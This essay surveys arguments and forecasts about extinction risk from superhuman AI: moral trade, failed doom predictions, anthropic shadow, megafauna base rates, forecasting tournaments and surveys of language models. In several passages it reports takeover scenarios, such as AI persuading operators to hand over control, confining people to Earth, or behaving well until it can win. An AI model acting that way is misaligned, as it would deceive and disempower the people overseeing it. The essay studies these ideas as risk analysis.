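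People who care only a little about morality might also gain by acting together, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). Suppose each of a million people values a pound spent on preventing suffering a thousandth as much as a pound spent on themselves. None of them would give a pound alone. But if they all agreed to give one, each would lose a pound and see a million pounds go to the cause, which each would value as much as £1,000 spent on themselves.

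Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over resources. Giving in leaves him less to spend on good things, but if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. On theories that weigh suffering heavily, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied this closely. They think that if people could prevent such threats, trade would produce a mostly great future on every theory except the linear ones.

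Concentrated power is another danger, because a small ruling group may contain nobody with the right values. It could also, by chance, contain an unusually large share of such people. But if trade lets a minority achieve a lot with little power, raising its share of power from 1% to 10% does less than ten times as much good, so the lucky cases don't make up for the unlucky ones.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of the value of the best feasible future. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, leaving aside futures worse than extinction. This average limits the probability of a mostly great future but is not itself that probability. If no future is worth less than zero and the average is 10%, the chance of a future worth at least 50% is at most 20%.

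### What the scale leaves out

A future that scores close to zero on this scale can still be wonderful. Moorhouse made this point himself in April 2026, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum. He worried that measuring futures against the best feasible one makes a world with a tiny fraction of the maximum value sound barren, even though its joy, freedom and discovery could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. Common-sense utopia easily passes the tests of survival and human control.

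He also described coherent views on which a great future is still achievable. For example, someone might care mainly about their own part of the universe and ask only that nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. They could be confident of getting what they want even if they expected strangers with very different values to run nearly everything.

Another participant, Rafael, doubted that humanity should aim at a narrow target that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to miss. They compare eutopia to a small island that an expedition is trying to reach. Rafael preferred to think of society as a ship already sailing through better and worse waters, and to focus on improving the ship. Moorhouse hoped that the two approaches would lead to similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

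A questioner in the same thread suggested that the future might be neutral on average, because people's descendants could become so unlike them. Moorhouse replied that the essays leave out futures worse than extinction to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures very unlikely. The product model can't represent them, since multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result. Including them would lower the average value of the future, perhaps by a lot if they contained enough suffering.

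## The case from historical base rates

Some people distrust long arguments about what a superintelligence would want, and prefer to start from what has already happened. The record of earlier doom predictions is fairly reassuring, since people are still here, but many other large animals, including mammoths, died out after humans arrived.

### Predictions of doom that failed

Ben Landau-Taylor describes a century of failed predictions in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He begins after the First World War, when politicians and writers across the West expected that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through bombing. Bombers did flatten cities in the Second World War, but Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7%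 of Europeans, much the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki outgrew their prewar populations within about a decade.

After 1945 the predictions became more specific. People feared that nuclear fallout would make the whole Earth radioactive. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the idea of mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) described a world that used up its raw materials and poisoned itself with waste. In the 1980s people feared nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight and crops fail, and then that global warming would make the planet uninhabitable. Landau-Taylor thinks that fear of AI is following the same course, in which intellectuals show that a disaster is possible in principle, popularisers present it as imminent, and most people lose interest after twenty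 or thirty years.

He writes that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. He accepts that technology's power to destroy has kept growing, and he does not conclude that AI is safe. His history is a reason to ask for a complete argument before believing the next prediction of apocalypse, but it doesn't provide a probability.

Some of the predictions on his list are untested rather than failed. The famines were predicted for a particular time and did not happen, but nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so nobody knows what one would do to the climate. Landau-Taylor thinks that smoke from oil fires and wildfires has behaved in ways that count against nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) describes a continuing disagreement, in which one team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion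 people and another predicts much less soot.

Other dangers shrank because people acted to reduce them. As Landau-Taylor points out, rich countries made factories filter their waste, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. These cases are reassuring about AI only if people can also fix its problems in time.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, is much more dismissive. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he considers fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive". According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he has called the people who spread such fears "apocalyptic cults". He has also compared their worries to those of past rulers who disliked coffee because they thought coffee houses bred revolution.

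A single false alarm from history is almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Someone who searches for a silly panic is practically certain to find at least one, whether AI is harmless or deadly. The likelihood ratio is therefore about one, so the coffee story should not change anyone's estimate.

People can just as easily list dangers that the public took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To learn anything from such lists, someone would have to collect past warnings without knowing how they turned out, then count how many were right. Nobody seems to have done this. People who worry about AI also choose an example by its outcome when they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This example shows only that a confident expert can be wrong.

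Many of the old warnings were also more accurate than people remember. Coffee houses helped revolutionaries organise, machines put textile workers out of work, and literate people stopped memorising long poems. The people who gave these warnings were mostly wrong in missing the benefits or in expecting the harm to bring down the whole of society. Most people today think the changes were worth it, but they judge by modern values, and a king who lost his throne would have judged differently. Human extinction differs from these cases because it would leave no later generation to judge whether it had been worth it.

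A more sweeping argument, from 2010, is that belief in the singularity is one of a great many beliefs that a new world is coming, whether good or evil, and that none of these has ever come true. Ryan Briggs has similarly compared the singularity to religious prophecies about the end of the world.

The success rate of zero depends on what the class includes. Farming and the Industrial Revolution both produced what an earlier person would have called a new world, and the economist Robin Hanson prefers to compare the singularity with earlier jumps in the speed of economic growth. Forecasters call this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". In any case, the argument is about whether a singularity will happen. Predictions of paradise and of hell are in the same class and have the same record of failure, so someone who accepts that a singularity is coming can't use the argument to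 judge whether it will be good or bad.

Part of the 2010 argument is also out of date. The argument was that predictions based on technology nowhere near existing rarely come true, and that superhuman AI was such a prediction. That description of superhuman AI was reasonable at the time, but AI agents now do part of the research that goes into new AI, so a sceptic has to argue about how much further AI will go or how dangerous it will be. Landau-Taylor argues about the danger, writing that the technology of 2026 does not seem especially close to destroying civilisation.

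### What humanity's long survival shows

Humanity has survived for much longer than people have been predicting its end. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that record of survival to calculate how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. These causes include asteroids, volcanoes and any other natural threat our ancestors faced, including those nobody has identified yet.

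If the risk of extinction is the same every year, at a rate $\mu$, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is:

$$P(\text{survive } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\mu t}$$

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been roughly one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so a higher risk is unlikely but plausible. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and applying the same one-in-ten threshold to it puts the yearly risk below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

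An obvious worry about this method is that nobody can record their own extinction. However dangerous the past was, people will always look back on one in which their ancestors survived. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay replying to Briggs, uses this point against the argument from failed prophecies. It suggests that doomsday preachers may often be right, and that we only hear about the times they were wrong.

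Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate the risk of events that could kill everyone, because the record leaves out histories that nobody could be alive to observe. They called these histories the "anthropic shadow".

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that humanity's survival is evidence about the risk of extinction, even though people could not have observed anything else. He imagines a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is not evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher only looked at people who were still alive. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had lived to 100, that would be good evidence that the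 diet was healthy. Thomas thinks humanity's survival is like this second case.

Suppose that on 1,000 planets the chance of extinction is 1% each century, and on another 1,000 it is 50%. After ten centuries, about 904 of the safer planets still have inhabitants, but only about one of the dangerous planets does. Every survivor has a past without extinction, and nearly all of them would be right to conclude that they live on a safer planet.

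Events that might kill everyone, but usually don't, are a little more complicated. Suppose a type of volcanic eruption has a 10% chance of ending all life. Planets with living observers tend to have had fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, because some planets with many eruptions have lost their inhabitants. But long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the number of eruptions in the geological record is a fair guide to the true rate.

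A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* reached the same conclusion using a coin and a tile. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and each head might turn a blue tile red. People who still see a blue tile will on average have had fewer heads than the coin's bias would predict, but their best estimate of that bias is still the share of flips that came up heads. The essay's author replied that people can see a red tile but can't see anything once they are dead. Thomas answers this objection by imagining a Martian who was never in danger and studies Earth's history from a distance. The Martian would treat a long run without a fatal eruption as evidence that such eruptions are rare, and Thomas sees no reason why a person on Earth with the same facts should disagree.

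Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the worry about survivorship more seriously than Thomas does, but find that it makes little difference to their figures. Suppose species like ours usually died out after about 1,000 years and needed a million years to develop science. The few that developed science would have done so unusually early, and their scientists would find that their species was only about 1,000 years old. Our scientists find that our species is much older. In the simplest model, where science depends on a single lucky step, correcting for survivorship raises the limits on the yearly risk of extinction by less than a factor of two.

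The correction is large only if science takes an almost fixed length of time to develop, with hardly any chance of arriving early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

Survivorship bias is an even weaker explanation for failed predictions of disasters short of extinction. If the famines Ehrlich predicted had happened, billions of people would still have been alive to record them. And if humanity had survived mainly by luck, there should be evidence of narrow escapes. The eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago once seemed to be one, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that newer evidence makes it unlikely that humans nearly died out.

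Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is good evidence about natural risks but almost no evidence about superintelligence, because the calculation only covers risks that have stayed the same or fallen over that time. No superintelligence existed during those years, so people would have been just as likely to survive them whether superintelligence is harmless or deadly.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear weapons to show how quickly a new risk can exceed the limits on natural risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, his lower figure still gives a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the highest natural risk they consider credible. Modern life may also have made some natural dangers worse. A new disease can now travel by plane, and a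 country might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

### Animals that met a more capable species

People who worry about AI also argue from history, often by comparing humans with gorillas. Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, although gorillas are much stronger. He argued that humanity's fate could depend on AI in the same way if AI becomes more intelligent than people.

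In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tries to quantify this comparison and several others. His subject is superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). He starts with history because research on forecasting suggests that the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it. He calls his estimates rough and wants readers to adjust them.

The worst case in his data is the megafauna, the large animals that lived alongside early humans. About half of these species, and 67% of their genera (groups of related species), died out after humans arrived, between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago.

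But humans are only one intelligent species. There are eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the others has driven another species to extinction. If all eight count as cases of an intelligent species arriving, the average share of megafauna species destroyed per case is 50% divided by eight, or about 6%. If all 450 or so species of primate count, the average is about 0.1%. Counting all primates instead of humans alone lowers the estimate of the risk by a factor of about 450, even though the extinctions are the same.

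The right denominator for the base rate depends on what made humans so destructive. If power over other species rises steadily with intelligence, the harmless record of chimpanzees and gorillas is relevant. But perhaps there is a threshold that only humans have crossed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, observes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. This counts against the view that greater intelligence always brings control. It offers little comfort, though, because a superintelligence would be far past any threshold that humans have crossed, and so would be more like humans than chimpanzees in this respect.

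How suddenly humans arrived seems to have mattered as well. Humans evolved in Africa and had spread through Eurasia long before they reached Australia and the Americas. Freitas-Groff reports that between 11% and 26% of megafauna died out in Africa and Eurasia, compared with 62% to 80% in Australia and the Americas. He compares this to the fear that AI might become superhuman very suddenly. A slow singularity would give people more time to adapt, but they would still have decades at best, whereas African animals had hundreds of thousands of years.

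Most species have fared better than the megafauna. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900. At the natural rate, the 29,400 species in the study would lose about six per century. The actual loss is far higher, but it is still less than 2% of those species. Freitas-Groff also looks at mammals that people have introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a given bird species' chance of dying out by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters had no measurable effect.

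The closest comparison may be with other kinds of human, who would have needed much the same food and land as our ancestors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. AI systems don't eat meat or catch diseases, but if they need land and energy, they could compete with people for those. A more hopeful difference is that people can try to choose what AI is like, while the mammoths had no say in how humans turned out.

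### Putting numbers on the comparisons

For the first fifty years of superhuman AI, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that it causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. The figures in brackets are his weighted averages.

| Past cases | Chance of extinction | Share under AI control | Reason to use them | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 to 67% (6.7%) | Near 0 to 50% (6.0%) | Arguments about the dangers of intelligence should apply to animals too | Disease and hunting killed many animals, and AI may work differently |
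| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.06% (0.005%) | – | They give an idea of how hard it is to kill everyone | Asteroids don't pursue goals |
| Past inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% (3.9%) | 1.3% to 18% (14%) | AI is an invention | Someone has to decide which inventions seemed threatening |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% (0.07%) | 34% to 69% (31%) | Future AI may resemble present AI | There were very few deaths to extrapolate from |
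| Governments and companies | – | 4.7% to 50% (20%) | They can do things that no individual can | They consist of people, who often give them resources willingly |
| Faulty products | Near 0 to 59% (2.3%) | – | There is plenty of data | A faulty car is very different from a misaligned AI |

Some of these numbers are unreliable. The average share of the economy under AI control, 31%, is lower than the lowest estimate supposedly included in it, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The "share" for inventions is a different kind of quantity, the chance that a major invention transforms the world. The high figure for faulty products is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, usually for faults that would never kill anyone. The data on AI accidents stop in 2023, when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

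The species figures needed an extra assumption about time. Humans took tens of thousands of years to kill off the megafauna, so an AI that moved at the same speed would have done almost nothing after fifty years. But an AI might do as much thinking in fifty years as humanity did in all that time. Freitas-Groff gives the two possibilities equal weight, which roughly halves many of the estimates.

His overall range for extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average is about 4% or about 0.03%, depending on how he calculates it. An ordinary average depends mostly on the highest estimates, while a geometric average gives very low estimates much more influence. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric average is only 0.1%. The choice of method changes his answer by a factor of more than 100, and the history of asteroids and mammoths doesn't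 show which method to use.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%, far higher than either average. Freitas-Groff concludes that most of his comparisons don't support a chance above one half, and that a high estimate must rely heavily on the megafauna. He also thinks the comparisons give good reason to take the risk seriously. Someone who accepted his figures would expect people to survive but could still find the risk too high, just as they would refuse to board a plane with a 4% chance of crashing.

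If every AI system carries its own small risk of catastrophe, the total risk grows with the number of systems. With 1,000 independent systems and a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%. Real systems would not be independent, since many would share the same design and flaws, but a world with many superhuman AIs could still be riskier than a world with one.

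### What harmless inventions can tell us

The estimate based on past inventions depends heavily on an assumption that has nothing to do with history. It seems the most natural estimate because AI is an invention and no invention has yet killed everyone.

Let $r$ be the unknown chance that a threatening invention causes extinction. Freitas-Groff starts with a prior called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which spreads its probability symmetrically between 0 and 1, with more of it near the two ends. If $n$ inventions in a row turn out to be harmless, the probability of that record is $(1-r)^n$. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior by this probability, so the new distribution is proportional to:

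$$r^{-0.5}(1-r)^{-0.5} \times (1-r)^n = r^{-0.5}(1-r)^{n-0.5}$$

This is a Beta(0.5, $n$ + 0.5) distribution. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, which gives:

$$\text{mean risk} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + (n + 0.5)} = \frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

In effect, the prior adds half a deadly invention and half a harmless one to the historical record. With no history, the estimated risk is 50%. After nine harmless inventions it is 5%, and after 81 it is 0.6%. These last two figures are close to the ends of Freitas-Groff's range. He gets a high figure when he groups similar inventions together and a low one when he counts them separately. The estimate therefore depends on whether two kinds of bomb count as one invention or two, even though that choice should have little bearing on AI.

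The prior matters just as much. The table below gives the mean risk for four different priors.

| Prior | Before any history | After 9 harmless inventions | After 99 harmless inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Everyone's estimate of the risk falls as evidence accumulates, but someone who started with the last prior still ends up with about a hundredth of the estimate of someone who started with the first. On most questions, evidence brings people with different priors closer together. Here the numerator of each estimate comes entirely from the prior, and only an actual extinction could add to it.

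History is strong evidence against some very high extinction rates. If each of nine threatening inventions had had a 40% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would have been $0.6^9$, or about 1%. At 20% each, it would have been about 13%, which is too high to rule out that rate. Freitas-Groff considers 5% more of an upper limit than a best guess, because the estimate starts from even odds and ignores how long humanity has already lasted. A pessimist would object that earlier inventions aren't comparable, since none could make its own plans.

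### Why control is likelier than extinction

Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of human resources, with an average of about 16% to 26%. He was surprised that this share was so much higher than the risk of extinction.

Taking control of most of something is much easier than destroying all of it. Extinction requires the death of nearly every person, including people on remote islands and in submarines. Humans have taken over about half of the world's habitable land without wiping out most of the species that lived there. Wildlife populations have fallen by an average of 69% since 1970, a much greater loss than the number of extinctions suggests. Governments and companies also control an enormous share of the world's wealth, and they depend on people being alive.

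The other reason is that history contains examples of transformation. No invention has caused human extinction, but writing and the steam engine changed how nearly everyone lived. Suppose 3 out of 20 major inventions transformed the world. With a few cases to count, the choice between the Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(1, 1) priors hardly matters, since the first gives a mean of 3.5/21, or 17%, and the second gives 4/22, or 18%.

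The larger figure differs from the probability that people lose control of their future. If a company used AI to run all its factories, the factories might count towards the AI's share even if the human owners could still change the AI's instructions or switch it off. Some of the past transformations in the data also made people much better off. Freitas-Groff therefore expects the risk of an existential catastrophe to lie between his two ranges. He thinks AI could be ten times as likely to confine people to Earth, by force or by manipulation, as to kill them all.

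## The case that no probability can be justified

Freitas-Groff calculated an average extinction risk of about 4% or about 0.03%, depending only on how he took the average. Some critics think a gap that wide is a good reason to stop giving numbers. They argue that nobody can justify a probability to a person who doubts it, but they do not claim that a singularity would go well.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case about government decisions. They don't object to forecasts by researchers or companies, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they could accept, and that a number alone isn't one. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They think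 people forget to ask when the forecast is about AI, because most other risk figures people see come from a proper method.

### Induction, deduction and track records

A forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic with similar past cases (induction), a reliable theory (deduction), or a good record of earlier forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Induction works well for car insurance. An insurer who used a different set of drivers might get an answer 20% higher or lower, which is good enough to set prices. Induction is harder to apply to politics. No country had left the euro by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit would still have belonged to broader classes of events, such as failed negotiations or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much further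 from anything on record. The uncertainty is mainly about whether people can build a superintelligence and whether they would lose control of it, and they don't see how anyone could learn that from past animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution. They call the difference between these cases one of degree, and they accept that history may hold lessons that nobody can put into numbers.

Deduction from a good enough theory can give a probability without past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable.

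Asteroids are the one threat to human existence for which Narayanan and Kapoor accept an estimate. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, modeled how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and extended that relationship to impacts far larger than any they have seen. They then use nuclear test data and some physics to work out what size of impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have assumed that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, knowing this would not show who would end up in control.

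Plenty of data would not be enough to justify a probability without the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a neat statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists wipe out humanity in the next 50 years, but titotal advises against taking this seriously. Although the data cover attacks of very different sizes, extinction is about seven orders of magnitude larger than the largest of them, and a slight bend in the curve could change the answer a thousandfold.

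### How long it would take to spot a bad forecaster

People might trust an estimate that a forecaster can't explain because the forecaster has often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, correctly predicting every recent election would not make someone's predictions about aliens believable.

They also give a statistical argument about two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Each answers a separate list of questions about events whose true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always gives the true chance. G does too, except that it never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. G therefore exaggerates some risks ten-thousandfold, and a sensible scoring system ought to show that F is better.

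One common system is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Let $\varepsilon$ be G's minimum, here 0.01. Only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the events have a true chance below the minimum, and even on those events F's expected advantage is only around the size of $\varepsilon$. Over all the events, then, F's average advantage is roughly $\varepsilon^2$, or 0.0001. Luck has a much bigger effect, since the variance of a single score is about 0.1. After $N$ forecasts, the random error in the average is about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, and F's advantage is clear only when this error is much smaller than $\varepsilon^2$:

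$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}} \ll \varepsilon^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8$$

After a hundred million forecasts each, the random error is about a third of F's advantage. Reaching the same ratio with the Brier score, which uses the squared error of each forecast, would take around a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G are given different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both equally and cancel out. On the same assumptions, around a hundred thousand shared questions would be enough, or around a thousand if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%. A forecasting institute could conceivably ask a thousand questions about rare events. It would be harder to find rare events similar enough to an AI catastrophe that success on them would be evidence of skill at forecasting one, which is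 the reference class problem again.

The logarithmic score also penalizes mistakes unevenly. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. Someone who is unsure is therefore safer near the top of their range. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in 10,000, the forecast with the best expected score is the average, about 5%, which is half the high figure but 500 times the low one.

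Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high because of who makes them. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They admit that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but leave these out because the people calling for restrictions cite the high estimates and so have the burden of proof. This argument can't establish that the true risk is lower than people say, though it may be a fair rule for a political debate.

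### What surveys and tournaments have found

Forecasters can still disagree widely after months of trying to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute. Superforecasters have exceptionally good records at predicting things like elections and wars. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the institute's graph.

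The organisers offered money for changing other people's minds, but few people changed theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models of what powerful AI would do, only speculation that anyone might offer. Participants speculated that an AI might persuade the operators of vital systems to hand over control, that it might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

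The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the participants' near-term forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

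Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as bioweapons and the price of hydrogen, the two groups were about equally accurate. This weakens the case for trusting the experts about extinction. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with how worried they were about the long-term risks. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that track records can't settle the matter, although 38 questions is a small sample and more questions will have answers in 2030.

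Later surveys have asked different people about different disasters:

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
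| Experts surveyed in 2026, assuming slow AI progress | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, assuming rapid AI progress | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI systems used as forecasters, 2026 | AI kills around a billion people by 2050 | Under 5% |

The 2026 expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They are for the death of a tenth of humanity, which is much easier to cause than extinction, so comparing them with the tournament's extinction figures can't show that experts have become more worried. In 2022 the median superforecaster already put the chance of a disaster of that smaller size at about 2% by 2100, over five times their figure for extinction.

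Most of these forecasts also combine the chance that superhuman AI arrives with the chance that it goes badly. Someone who sees a 30% chance that superhuman AI arrives, and a 3% chance that it arrives and kills everyone, must think there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives. The estimate that assumes rapid progress comes closest to addressing how a singularity would turn out, since that scenario includes AI that can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. But the estimate covers only mass death, not a loss of human control.

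The wording of a question can affect the estimate far more than the choice of experts. In a survey of 912 college graduates that titotal describes, the median respondent gave AI a 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. People from the same sample were then shown examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The first question therefore can't have simply measured a settled opinion. Experts have presumably thought more about the risk, but nobody knows how much rewording the question would change their answers.

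Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions tended to fall into two sets: some expected AI to remain a tool that people could always switch off, and others expected it to become an agent that would try to preserve itself. The most sceptical experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and 63% of all those surveyed had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name.

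Field sees this as a reason to explain the ideas better. But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so the survey can't show that reading would persuade the rest. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship.

### Whether agreement among AI models is evidence

Estimates of the risk vary much less among language models than among AI researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

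Language models learn from much the same text, including newspaper articles about p(doom) and the results of surveys like this one. Agreement among them may therefore be little better evidence than one agency report printed in 241 newspapers. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned experts, researchers, polls or forecasters. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

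A standard formula shows how little the number of models may matter. If the errors of $n$ estimates all have the same variance, and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the average of the estimates is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$$

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, the models together provide about as much information as two independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, because that would require knowing the true risk. It can't be inferred from how closely the models' answers agree either, since models that shared the same mistake would agree just as closely.

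Models that mostly repeat what people have written would also give about the same answer whether AI was harmless or deadly, so the likelihood ratio would be close to one. Kauk did find that more expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model that cost $0.03 per million units of input text gave 7.0%, and one that cost $16 gave 13.2%. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so the difference might reflect better judgment, or they might just have absorbed more of what worried people write. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still settle near 10%.

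Tetlock's latest project uses AI forecasters to estimate the chances of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). People can partly check these estimates, because it should be clear within a few years whether the smaller disasters have happened. A forecaster who predicts those well might deserve more trust about the larger ones, provided that large AI disasters have the same causes as small ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that the causes are the same, since they expect a superintelligence to behave well until it can win.

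### Why safe years may never settle it

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that people who start with different opinions about AI won't come to agree as evidence accumulates, as they often do on other questions, however much data they collect and however well they reason. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if people with different reasonable theories would converge on it once they had seen the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, even though no human has ever seen one, because each new observation of an orbit pushes everyone's estimate towards the same figure.

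Suppose Ann gives a 10% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity, and Ben gives 90%. Another year passes without a disaster. Ann expected this, and so did Ben, who thinks the danger will come later, from systems that nobody has built yet. The safe year was equally probable on both views, so the likelihood ratio is one and neither should change their estimate. Ann's odds of disaster stay at 1 to 9 and Ben's at 9 to 1, even after fifty such years.

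It would be different if Ben's theory implied that safe years were unlikely. The table shows what they should each believe after ten safe years, for three likelihood ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means a safe year is half as probable if AI will destroy humanity as it is if AI won't.

| Likelihood ratio for each safe year | Ann, starting at 10% | Ben, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 9.1% | 89% |
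| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

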